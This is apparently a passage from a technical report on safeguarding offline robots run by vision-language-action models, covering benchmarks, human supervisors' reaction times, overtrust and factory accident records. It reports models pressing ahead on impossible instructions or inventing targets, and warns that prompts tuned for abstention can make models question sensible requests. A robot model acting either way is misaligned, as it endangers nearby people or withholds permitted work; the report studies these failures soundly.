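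The bleach above the salad is such a combination, because neither the instruction "put away the shopping" nor a picture of a fridge is alarming by itself. A rule written for that case would be more reliable than the model's general knowledge.

### What a VLA does on its own

Without a reasoning model, the robot depends on the vision-language-action model (VLA) to detect that a task makes no sense. Everything a VLA outputs is movement, so it could refuse only by keeping the robot still.

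Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested how vision-language-action models (VLAs) respond to instructions that cannot be carried out as stated. They altered tasks from the LIBERO simulator so that the instruction contradicted itself, named an object that was not there, misstated where something was or demanded something physically impossible. They ran each of the 1,413 resulting tasks with and without a prompt telling the model to check for such problems. They paired every run with one in which the same model received the valid version of the task from the same starting position.

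All eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) completed the original goal less often when the instruction was invalid. The drop was at least 17.3 percentage points, and it reached 56.2 for OpenVLA. Lower success rates alone don't show that the models were being cautious, so Hou and colleagues examined the cases where a model had completed the valid version but failed the invalid one. The arm often still approached the original target, and over the first 20 actions it followed a path similar to the one in the valid run. They call this "Failed Persistence". Even when the object is missing, the reaching arm is as much in the way of a person nearby as it would be in a valid run.

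Prompting the models to check for problems did not reliably change this behaviour, and some models did worse on valid tasks when given this prompt. This fits the earlier finding by Darwish and colleagues that OpenVLA often performed one of its trained tasks whatever the instruction was.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can also complete a reasonable task in a dangerous way. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers five types of robot and 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. Its 13 risk categories include physical risks such as excessive force, as well as misleading instructions and obscured camera views. Each result is an average of 50 runs.

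The scoring records near misses as well as accidents. For each hazard, the software calculates a safety margin q at every moment. For an obstacle, q is the distance to it minus the minimum allowed. The run counts as a violation if q falls below zero, and as a warning if q is positive but smaller than a chosen buffer ε. With a minimum of 5 centimetres and a buffer of 3, an arm that passes a glass at 6 centimetres is in the warning zone. If it stays there for 40 time steps, its risk exposure time is 40, while an arm that passes quickly might score 2, even though neither hits the glass.

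Lyu and colleagues sort every run by whether the task succeeded and whether a violation occurred. Even the strongest model sometimes completed the task unsafely. Weaker models failed in more dangerous ways rather than by stopping early. Changes to the layout or the camera image reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did. Rearranging a home kitchen may therefore create more risk than phrasing a request differently.

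These margins measure force, heat, distance and the order of steps, so they would not detect bleach on a shelf above a salad unless someone had defined that shelf as a forbidden zone.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

When a task is fine but the instruction is unclear, asking for help is better than refusing. KnowNo, a method introduced in 2023, lets a robot decide when to ask. A language model proposes several actions and scores each one, and the robot keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out, but if there are several, it asks a person to choose.

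Suppose the instruction is "put the bottle away". The model might score the fridge at 0.46, the cupboard under the sink at 0.38, the bin at 0.12 and leaving the bottle where it is at 0.04. With a threshold of 0.2, two options remain, so the robot asks for help. Engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, which also limits false alarms in failure detectors. The remaining options will then include the correct action in a chosen share of tasks, say 90%, provided that new tasks resemble those used for calibration. In the other 10%, the robot may act wrongly without asking. It will also fail if it asks and nobody gives the right answer.

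A robot that asks about every possible option will ask too often. Slides by First Law Robotics, *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026), describe a later method called Introspective Planning, in which the robot consults a knowledge base and drops options that are possible but unreasonable. The slides also apply an older idea from decision theory, the value of information. Finding something out is worthwhile only if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the benefit of changing it, outweighs the burden of finding out. For example, if two shelves suit a bottle equally well, the robot should pick one without asking.

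Current models have the opposite problem and hardly ever ask for help. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested six general and robotic models on 6,069 instructions, each paired with one of 1,250 photographs from robot datasets. None of the instructions could be validly carried out as given. Some named an object that was absent or used a description that could fit several objects, as in "move the wooden block" when the table holds several different blocks. Others depended on personal taste, required a sense of smell or told the robot to turn off a monitor that was already off. The correct response was to abstain, which could mean asking for clarification.

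The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the predecessor of ER 2, abstained on 16.5%. Across all models, the abstention rate was 41.3% for missing objects but only 2.6% for ambiguous ones. In 964 of its errors, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible target, and in another 430 it invented a target not in the picture. More reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 family abstain less, possibly because it gave the models more opportunity to construct a workaround.

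A longer prompt made a large difference. The researchers tried three additions on 1,000 of the instructions.

| Addition to the prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| A policy stating when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples of abstaining | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The low scores therefore come more from a habit of acting than from an inability to recognise the problem. Correcting this takes little effort and needs no network connection once someone has written the text.

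However, this benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so a model that refused every instruction would have scored 100%. The improved prompts may also have made the models question sensible requests. If a household gives its robot 50 instructions a day and two are unclear, a robot that questions both of those and one in ten of the clear ones would ask roughly seven questions a day, five of them unnecessary.

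Some of the errors are also debatable. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed searching for an object that was not in the photograph, which is what a person would do if asked to fetch something from another room. The models responded only to still pictures and did not control a robot. A language model classified their answers and agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

The studies by Yeke and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues are both independent of Google, but they are not fully independent of each other because the same Purdue University research group worked on both.

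### Whether a reasoning model fits on the robot

The advice to pair an offline vision-language-action (VLA) model with a reasoning model comes from Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), which assigns semantic safety to the reasoning model. ER 2 cannot provide semantic safety offline because it exchanges video and commands with the robot over the internet.

An offline robot would need an open model that its owner can install, and such a model could fit in a robot computer's memory. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open vision-language model with 30 billion parameters, on local hardware. The model takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 15 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, the robot computer in Xu and colleagues' timings, has 128 gigabytes of memory. However, the model would have to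 share that memory with the VLA, along with processing time that is already short.

Lin and colleagues used the open model to predict which of ER 2's refusals would be easiest to overturn, not to control a robot. It found such tasks 2.4 times as often as random selection would. Making these predictions with a local model is useful before a robot goes offline, but the result is not evidence that the model could replace ER 2.

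None of these studies compares ER 2 with an open model on a robot's own computer, so it is uncertain how much accuracy an owner loses by switching. The closest comparison is in Yeke and colleagues' benchmark, which included Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model small enough to run on site. Qwen abstained on 9.2% of the instructions, the lowest rate of the six models, and ER 1.6 abstained on 16.5%. Both rates are too low for either model to be an adequate safeguard with a standard prompt. Yeke and colleagues tried their improved prompts only on two models that run in the cloud, so the obvious next experiment is to try them on Qwen.

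Two results suggest that a small model may do this job well. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 abstained at similar rates, and LabGuard's trained model did at least as well as a much larger one. Before using a robot, its owner could test the local and online models on the same 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, counting how many safe ones each model refuses and how many unsafe ones it accepts.

The gap may be wider for planning and carrying out tasks in general. Qin and colleagues report that on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts by adjusting its commands as it went, compared with 6.91% for the VLA π0.5. They also mention that using such a model adds delay and takes computing power.

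A reliable connection would not solve the problem either. Google writes on its responsible robotics page that Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to stop when people come close "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer model performs better in Google's tests, but a test score is not a calculated failure rate, so its stopping behavior cannot replace a light curtain or a certified scanner.

Google DeepMind bans the use of ER 2 for safety-critical work in healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that includes a robot carrying hot soup through a living room. Under the ban, a hospital cannot rely on ER 2 as the safeguard for a medication robot, online or offline. An open model would avoid Google's terms, but the hospital would still have no failure rate for that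 model.

### Asking for help when nobody is connected

A robot without a network connection cannot send its question to a remote operator, so it has to ask somebody in the building. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a pause is useful only if it leads to a concrete recovery action and leaves a record that people can review. It names three reasons to pause: missing information, a state of the world that the system cannot confirm, and missing authorisation. Each reason creates a different problem offline. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not report a trial on robots.

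Missing information is the easiest problem to fix, because anyone who knows, for example, which bottle the speaker meant can supply it. The person has to be within earshot, and the robot has to understand the answer using its own computer. A robot whose speech recognition runs on a remote server should have buttons or a touchscreen for answers. It should also check that someone is there before it asks, to avoid wasting time.

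A person nearby may be unable to confirm information that the robot cannot check itself. If a medication robot's list of prescriptions is six hours old, a visitor cannot tell it whether a doctor has changed the dose. Authorisation is harder, because a child may answer "yes" to a question about the stove. The robot therefore needs a way to identify who is answering, such as a staff badge or a code, and the site has to decide beforehand whose answer counts. Experiments with supervisors can test whether those people answer correctly under pressure.

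The robot also needs a safe way to wait for help. A wheeled robot with an empty gripper should park beside the wall. A robot holding a full pan should put it down before it asks. A humanoid should sit or return to its dock.

Finally, the wait needs a time limit and an action to follow when that limit is reached. The right limit depends on how quickly the situation gets worse. The settings below are examples; each site would have to choose its own.

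| Situation | Who may answer | How the robot waits | What happens after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: two patients have the same surname | A nurse with a badge | Parked outside the room, medicine locked | After 10 minutes, it returns the medicine to the pharmacy |
| Factory: a part does not match the order | The line operator | Part in a reject tray, arm still | After 2 minutes, it continues with the next part |
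| Home: a pan is smoking and nobody is in the kitchen | Any adult | It sounds an alarm and keeps its distance | After 15 seconds, it turns off the hob, if someone has tested that it can |
| Home: the robot cannot tell which clothes to wash | Any resident | At its dock | It leaves the clothes and asks again in the evening |

Silence does not count as permission in any of these cases. The engineer should put the limits and the actions that follow in the small supervisory program that model checking can verify, so that they still apply when the reasoning model is wrong or has crashed.

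## Experiments on people who supervise robots

An offline robot that needs help or needs to be stopped depends on someone nearby to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. Safety standards contain little about how well people do this. According to *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, the standards for robots that share space with people treat the operator's abilities as constant and do not account for slower reactions when the operator is tired. In experiments, people who expect trouble can press a button within half a second, but people do much worse when faults are rare or when they have come to trust the robot.

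### Time to press a stop button

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response time into three parts:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

Tp is the time to see that the arm is moving dangerously, Td the time to decide whether to press the button, and Tm the time to move the hand to it. They estimate Tm with Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

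Tm = I · log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. Reaching a 4-centimetre button from 30 centimetres away would take 0.21 to 0.36 seconds.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) measured only how long the hand movement took. Twelve men held a control pendant, watched a real industrial arm and pressed the stop button when the arm moved erratically. After 20 practice stops, the movement took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, and was fastest with a large button on the front of the pendant. A supervisor who has to cross the room to reach a button would take longer.

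Helander and colleagues measured the whole response in nine men, who watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a button when it went past its usual end point. This happened three times in 20 to 30 movements. At 15 centimetres a second, the men took about 0.40 seconds to respond and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres a second, they took 0.25 seconds because the error was easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 centimetres.

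These men knew where the arm should stop and expected it to go wrong within minutes, and people react more slowly when they are surprised. In an earlier experiment that Helander and colleagues describe, people pressed a button to raise a robot and it moved towards them instead. They stopped it after 0.53 seconds on average, but the mean plus two standard deviations, which covers most of the slower responses, was 1.42 seconds.

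Age and a second task also affect reaction time. In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) asked nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 to press a button when a real industrial arm started moving. When they only watched, the mean reaction time plus three standard deviations was about 0.5 seconds in both groups. When they did mental arithmetic with one hand resting on the arm, it was 0.56 seconds for the young group and 0.86 seconds for the older group.

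The table shows how far an arm would travel during these response times. The lower speed is the maximum "slow speed" in the American robot standard of the 1980s, and the higher one is the top forward speed of Fukaya's robot.

| Person responding | Response time | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a familiar movement, average | 0.31 s | 8 cm | 31 cm |
| Older person, only watching, slow response | 0.50 s | 13 cm | 50 cm |
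| Older person, doing arithmetic, slow response | 0.86 s | 22 cm | 86 cm |
| Surprised by a movement towards them, slow response | 1.42 s | 36 cm | 142 cm |

The arm also travels further while it brakes. Fukaya calculated that a person standing half a metre from his robot would have half a second to stop it at full speed, so even an attentive older supervisor might use all of that time reacting and leave none for braking. The Mantis arm, at its top speed of 10 metres a second, would cross a metre in 0.1 seconds, before the practised participants in Collins's experiment had reached the button.

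A supervisor also cannot reliably protect somebody else who walks into the robot's path, because only an automatic protective stop is fast enough. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates that a person moving at 1.6 metres a second crosses a 75-centimetre warning zone in 0.47 seconds. If a supervisor rather than a light curtain had to stop the Siemens humanoid, the worst-case time would rise from 1.1 seconds to between 1.6 and 2.5 seconds, during which a person walking towards it would cover 2.6 to 4 metres.

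### Recognising a wrong movement

A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) may never repeat a movement exactly, so its supervisor has no usual end point to compare each movement with. She first has to work out what the robot is trying to do.

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, tested whether a display on a robot helps people predict where its arm will move. Forty-two people watched a real Sawyer arm move towards one of six targets and selected the target on a tablet as early as they could. The robot's screen showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or neither. In the final block, people took 3.9 seconds on average with eyes or arrows and 4.2 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance. Eye tracking suggested that the people who saw eyes found the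 target earlier, though they did not select it measurably faster.

In two trials the display pointed the wrong way. Only nine of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed, and trust in the robot rose after that block of trials. Most had said they rarely or never used the display. This experiment gives little reason to count lights and arrows as a safeguard, though they may still make a robot more pleasant to work beside.

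A four-second response is too slow to prevent a collision, but fast enough to stop a robot from putting a towel in the wrong basket. Taking manual control of a robot takes longer than stopping it because the person must also match the controls to the robot's position. For example, the bolting robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator steer with a stylus once the stylus points in the same direction as the tool.

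### Long waits for a rare fault

People get worse at spotting faults when there are few to spot. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants watched a screen for targets in blocks of 110 seconds. When 16 targets appeared in each block, the share they missed fell from 29% to about 17% as the experiment went on. When only two appeared, the share rose from 40% to as much as 76%. The 76% figure is rough because it is based on so few targets, but the two trends clearly went in opposite directions.

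Other laboratory studies have found similar results. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a 15% drop in detection within 30 minutes of monotonous work. Fukaya found that people responded more slowly to a real robot arm once they had to wait more than two minutes for it to move, even when watching it was their only task.

Much less evidence comes from real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies in a medical database on declining vigilance, but only four from real workplaces. One found that radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators.

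The percentages from screen tasks therefore don't transfer to robots, but the effect of rarity probably does. The hospital robot in the earlier example fails at four of its 200 daily tasks, so its supervisor would wait hours between failures rather than a minute. The finding applies most directly to a factory operator whose job is to watch the machine. A nurse or a parent isn't watching continuously, so the robot has to get their attention.

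A robot's own sound does not reliably alert people that it has started moving. In a preliminary test, Fukaya's participants listened for the motor of a small robot arm outside their field of view, in a room about as noisy as an office. They missed the start in 30% of attempts at 50 centimetres and in half of them at 150 centimetres. They responded fastest with a hand on the arm, because its movement tugged at them whether or not they were paying attention.

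Physical involvement may also help people correct a robot. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wearing a robotic gripper recovered from most of its faulty grasps and did not drop significantly more objects than before the errors began. They could feel the object slipping, whereas someone who looks up from a patient's chart after an alarm has to work out what happened.

### Trust after a visible mistake

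Supervisors may notice a robot's fault and still trust the robot over their own judgment. The best-known experiment on this is Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant first followed a robot in an ordinary guidance task. The building then filled with artificial smoke, a fire alarm sounded, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot again. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. At 95% confidence, at least 89% of similar people would do the same.

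The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that some people in follow-up tests followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants refused to follow only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

Participants may have followed the robot because they knew they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought that following it was part of the experiment, rather than because they trusted it. A later paper from the same line of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), acknowledges that it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in a study. The participants were also evacuees who had not been told to check the robot and had no stop button. The result is good evidence that one bad performance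 does not reliably make people sceptical, but it cannot show how often a trained supervisor would defer to a robot.

In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, participants clearly distinguished correct from faulty behaviour in two kinds of robot and trusted the faulty ones less. They had time to compare the robots and nothing was at stake, so the lower trust they reported on a questionnaire may not lead to different decisions in an emergency such as a fire.

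Robots can also persuade people to continue a task they want to stop. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes two studies in which a robot urged people to carry on with a tedious visual search after they asked to stop. They complied for up to 11 minutes, though less than when a human urged them. The task was harmless, so this does not show that people would let a robot do something dangerous. Still, a robot should not respond to a stop request by explaining that it has nearly finished.

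### Checking a delivery with minutes to spare

If a robot leaves the wrong tablets at a ward, a nurse may have several minutes to catch the mistake before a patient swallows them. Whether she catches it depends on how carefully she checks deliveries from a robot that is nearly always right.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the defects marked. The markings were perfect for the first three blocks of 80 images but left out five defects in the fourth. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five defects, and people checking after the robot found 3.3.

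The two groups said they tried equally hard, and both looked at nearly all of each board, but the people with a robot partner apparently paid less attention. A log of where a supervisor looked or how long she spent would therefore not prove that she had checked properly.

Even so, the second check was worth having. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and the person checking after it reduced that to 1.7. People working alone would have missed about 15 if their miss rate had held across all 96. The participants were students doing a screen task for one session, with no patients involved, so the exact rates will not carry over to a ward. People there may well relax more behind a reliable robot after six months without an error.

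### False alarms and needless stops

Helander and colleagues treat the decision to press a stop as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people separate a real signal from noise. A supervisor should press only if what she sees is at least β times as likely in a dangerous situation as in a safe one, where

β = (1 − p)/p · (a + c)/(b + d)

Here p is the share of situations that are dangerous, a is the value of leaving a safe robot alone, b is the loss from missing a danger, c is the loss from stopping a robot needlessly, and d is the value of stopping the robot in time when there is a danger.

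The same formula applies to alarms. The first factor is the number of false alarms for every true one, which was 5.4 in the earlier hospital example. If the stakes in a real failure are ten times those in a needless visit, β is 0.54 and the nurse should go unless something suggests that all is well. With the more reliable robot, the first factor is about 22 and β rises to 2.2, so she would be justified in waiting for a further sign of trouble. Ignoring alarms can be a sensible response to a poor detector, and it remains so even if staff are told to be more careful.

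This model describes good decisions, and the 1987 experiment did not test it. Helander and colleagues note that people usually adjust less than they should according to the formula. They also warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can make an operator wait too long, because it makes a needless stop seem worse.

Intervening can have social drawbacks. In *Somatic Safety* (2025), dancers moved with real robot arms while a second person stood ready with a red button. When one arm came close to a dancer's thigh, the button operator pressed it. She said afterwards that she had worried about spoiling the dancer's enjoyment and had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly.

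People given a stop button may also use it because they are uncomfortable. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, asked 41 seated people to stop a walking humanoid when it came closer than they liked. The robot was 1.18 metres tall and approached at 0.4 metres a second. It stopped an average of 0.62 to 0.66 metres away with its arms down and about 0.98 metres away with its arms stretched forward. With the arms out, about 36% of the stops left it more than 1.1 metres away, compared with 8% with the arms down. A robot holding out a tray could therefore be stopped often by people in no danger, and lowering its arms until it arrives would be an easy improvement. The experiment measured comfort, so the distances don't show how people react in an emergency.

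### Supervising several robots

Nobody has established how many robots one person can safely supervise in hospitals, factories or homes, and even one robot can be too many. *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* reports that after the Sago mine disaster in 2006, one operator could not drive a rescue robot and keep track of its location at the same time. That robot needed steering, whereas an autonomous one needs only occasional attention.

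*Attune* (2026) studied people watching six robot views on one screen. They watched attentively when they understood what a robot was doing, but their gaze became passive when its purpose was unclear. One participant got bored when a robot was stuck and paid attention again once it seemed to have found something new. This is a problem for supervision because a stuck robot is the one that needs help. Participants could also see all six robots at once, which a supervisor walking between hospital wards could not.

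The time staff spend on alarms sets a rough upper limit on how many robots a site can supervise. If each of the 23.2 daily alarms in the hospital example takes five minutes to walk to and check, one robot uses nearly two hours of staff time a day. Four robots use almost eight hours, about a nurse's whole shift, mostly on false alarms. Before adding robots, a site should count how many alarms and questions its first one produces in a normal week.

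### Explanations, confirmations and drills

Explanations might keep a supervisor's attention on the right robot. One participant in *Attune* said they usually could not understand what the robot was trying to do, so a line of text such as "looking for the blue tray" could help. But this interview comment does not show that such text improves detection. Explanations can also do harm if they don't match what the robot does. The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* reports an experiment in which people performed worse when a robot's gestures contradicted its words.

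Scheduled confirmations have a longer record, though on railways. Train drivers have to hold down a pedal or respond to a regular signal to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) says that drivers learn to do this automatically, so they can keep responding correctly after losing track of their surroundings. The same probably applies to people who supervise robots, because the action is equally simple and repetitive. Answering "Is everything all right?" every ten minutes would show that somebody is present, but not that anybody has looked at the robot. Frequent requests for help could also train people to tap "yes" automatically.

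Practice helps with the physical part of stopping a robot. The button operator's doubt in *Somatic Safety* suggests that people should press the real button beforehand to learn how it feels when it works. Collins tested people immediately after 20 practice stops, so his times do not show how much of the skill remains months later. Drills are easy to arrange with an offline robot because they need no connection and the event log can record the response time.

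Drills can also train people to notice errors. Fukaya mentions that inspectors stay more alert when managers deliberately mix faulty items in with the good ones. A hospital could occasionally have its robot deliver a dummy package with the wrong name on it and record whether anyone objects. Unlike a confirmation prompt, this addresses the cause of missed targets in the screen experiment, which was their rarity. The dummy packages would have to be safe even if nobody caught them.

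### Robots that wait for permission

Much of this evidence counts against relying on supervisors to intervene to prevent harm. Supervision can work better if the robot stops by default and the person only authorises the next step. The person then has no deadline, and the robot waits if they are distracted, tired or in another room. Engineers are familiar with this arrangement. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives a person authorising a restart after a failure as a typical example of human control.

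Pagliara and colleagues built a robot that tightens bolts on pipe flanges and pauses after each step for the operator to validate the result. The operator sees camera images, a three-dimensional model and the forces on the tool, and can take manual control. They demonstrated the system under three kinds of fault: misaligned parts, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position, and a broken bolt driver. The demonstration shows that the system can recover from these faults when the operator is ready for them, but not how well an operator would still check the results after many bolts.

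The railway and circuit-board results suggest that she would check it badly. If the hospital robot asked for approval at five points in each of its 200 daily tasks, staff would give 1,000 approvals a day, nearly all of them routine. Asking once per task, just before the step that is hardest to undo, would reduce this to 200. The robot could reduce it further by asking only before it hands over medicine, uses heat or enters an occupied room.

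The form of the question matters too. A screen that reads "Medicine for Mr Jones. Confirm?" shows the nurse the robot's answer before she has formed her own. Having her scan the patient's wristband and the packet would be better, because even if she acts from habit, she can't scan them unless both are there. The students who inspected boards without seeing the robot's markings found more of the defects it had missed, which supports having people check before they see the robot's answer.

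Waiting for permission protects people only if the robot has a safe way to wait. The robot also moves between approvals, and a nurse who authorises a delivery has not agreed to every movement on the way. If a child runs in front of the robot during an approved step, the protective stop must trigger without waiting for the nurse.

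## Accident records from factories

Because experiments on supervisors are designed to prevent injuries, researchers use records of robots at work to learn who gets hurt. American factories have used robots since the early 1960s, and more than half of the recorded deaths happened while someone was doing maintenance on the robot.

### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. Die-casting and injection-moulding robots accounted for six deaths, forklifts and welding robots for four each, and presses for three.

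Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported a much higher earlier count. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne also works, had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's count covers two more years and should be larger, so he and the earlier researchers probably differed in what they treated as a robot accident. Layne notes that there is no unambiguous definition of a robot and believes his keyword search missed some cases.

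*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines nonfatal injuries, using the severe injury reports that employers file with the US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused fractures to the legs and feet.

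Insurance claims also record minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work.

| Record | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
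| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) |

The type of robot was unclear in the remaining Ohio claims. Mobile robots make up a larger share of the most recent records than of the other two sets. This would fit their spread through warehouses, but the three sets also differ in how serious an injury had to be for inclusion.

"Robot-related" covers a broad range of injuries in the Ohio data. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. Suresh and colleagues class three quarters of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but their definition includes ordinary applications such as welding and material handling. The figure is so broad that it is weak evidence about modern robot arms built to work beside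 people, which were rare in 2001.

Recorded accidents in Korea were similarly concentrated in factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers also used 89% of the country's industrial robots, so the concentration mostly reflects where the robots were.

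The number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues plausibly suggest that better safety standards and technology contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the firms. Staffing agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them from temporary workers in manufacturing, who may not know the machine or the site's rules.

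### Why maintenance is dangerous

In 24 of the 41 deaths (59%), the description mentions maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those descriptions specify the work, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share may be higher, because early descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. Layne attributes the difference at least partly to better record-keeping.

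Programming is also one of the risky tasks, though Layne gives no separate figure for it. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* quotes OSHA as saying that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment. During these tasks, the worker may be within the robot's reach. A fence usually doesn't protect someone repairing the robot, because they have to go inside it.

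People could have to enter a robot's space more often if it works offline. If no technician can diagnose a fault remotely, someone has to inspect the robot in person. A failure detector with many false alarms would send people into the robot's space unnecessarily, so its false-alarm rate affects their safety. A poor network can also lead to more visits, because a factory vehicle that makes a failsafe stop whenever it loses its signal may need someone to come and restart it.

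### Lockout

Lockout means cutting a machine off from all its sources of energy and physically preventing anyone from restoring them while a person is at risk. For a robot in a fenced cell, a typical procedure is:

1. Stop the robot and tell the people who work with it.
2. Switch off the main power and close the valves for compressed air or hydraulic fluid.
3. Put a personal padlock on each switch and valve, with a tag naming whoever holds the key.
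4. Release stored energy, for example by venting the pressure and propping up a raised arm.
5. Try to start the robot, to check that it cannot move.
6. Do the work, leave the cell and remove the padlock.

If three people go in, they attach three padlocks, and the robot stays without power until the last person has come out.

Lockout needs no network because the padlock physically holds the switch in the off position. The motors have no power even if a VLA outputs a movement or a remote operator sends a restart command. Pressing the emergency stop is not a substitute, because a colleague who cannot see the person inside might release the button and restart the machine.

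Some tasks cannot be done with the power off. An engineer teaching an arm a new path needs the arm to move, and some faults appear only when the power is on. The usual precautions are then to run the robot slowly and to give the person inside the cell a hand-held control that stops the arm when released. Neither precaution needs a network connection. A robot that runs a fixed program will normally repeat the movement the engineer has just seen, but one that runs a VLA may do something different the next time, so it is harder to justify testing it from inside the cell with the power on.

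Lockout also takes time. If isolating the power, checking and restarting take five minutes and a robot jams 12 times in a shift, a worker who follows the rules loses an hour, so some people will reach in instead. A factory can reduce that temptation by fixing the cause of the jams, or by having the robot bring a stuck part to a hatch in the fence where a worker can remove it from outside.

### A death at a die-casting machine

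NIOSH first investigated a robot-related death in 1984. The victim operated an automated die-casting system, in which a hydraulic robot took finished castings out of one machine and passed them to another for trimming. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* says that he had 15 years of experience in die casting and that a one-week robotics course had taken place three weeks before the accident. The accident unfolded in three steps:

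1. He entered the robot's working area to do maintenance, according to OSHA's *Robotics*.
2. He had not shut down the power or locked out the system, as Layne reports, so the robot could still move.
3. The robot struck him and pinned him between its back end and a steel safety pole.

The robot had not been locked out. With the power isolated and the hydraulic pressure released, it could not have driven itself into him. His recent training did not prevent the accident, nor did his experience, most of it presumably on machines without a robot. The safety pole increased the danger by leaving him no room to escape. The back of a robot's arm can also swing in the opposite direction to the gripper, so a person watching the gripper may not expect the back of the arm to hit them.

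An emergency stop would have helped only if the worker or someone else had pressed it in time, and surprised people are slow to do so. A remote operator watching on a camera would hardly have been faster. An automatic protective stop could have compensated for the missing lockout if it had covered every way into the cell and kept the robot from restarting while he was inside.

A network connection might have been more useful in an earlier case. Layne dates the first robot-related death in the United States to 1979, when a parts-retrieval arm struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. Someone watching remotely could have raised the alarm sooner, but so could a colleague on the floor or a local sensor that stopped the robot on contact.

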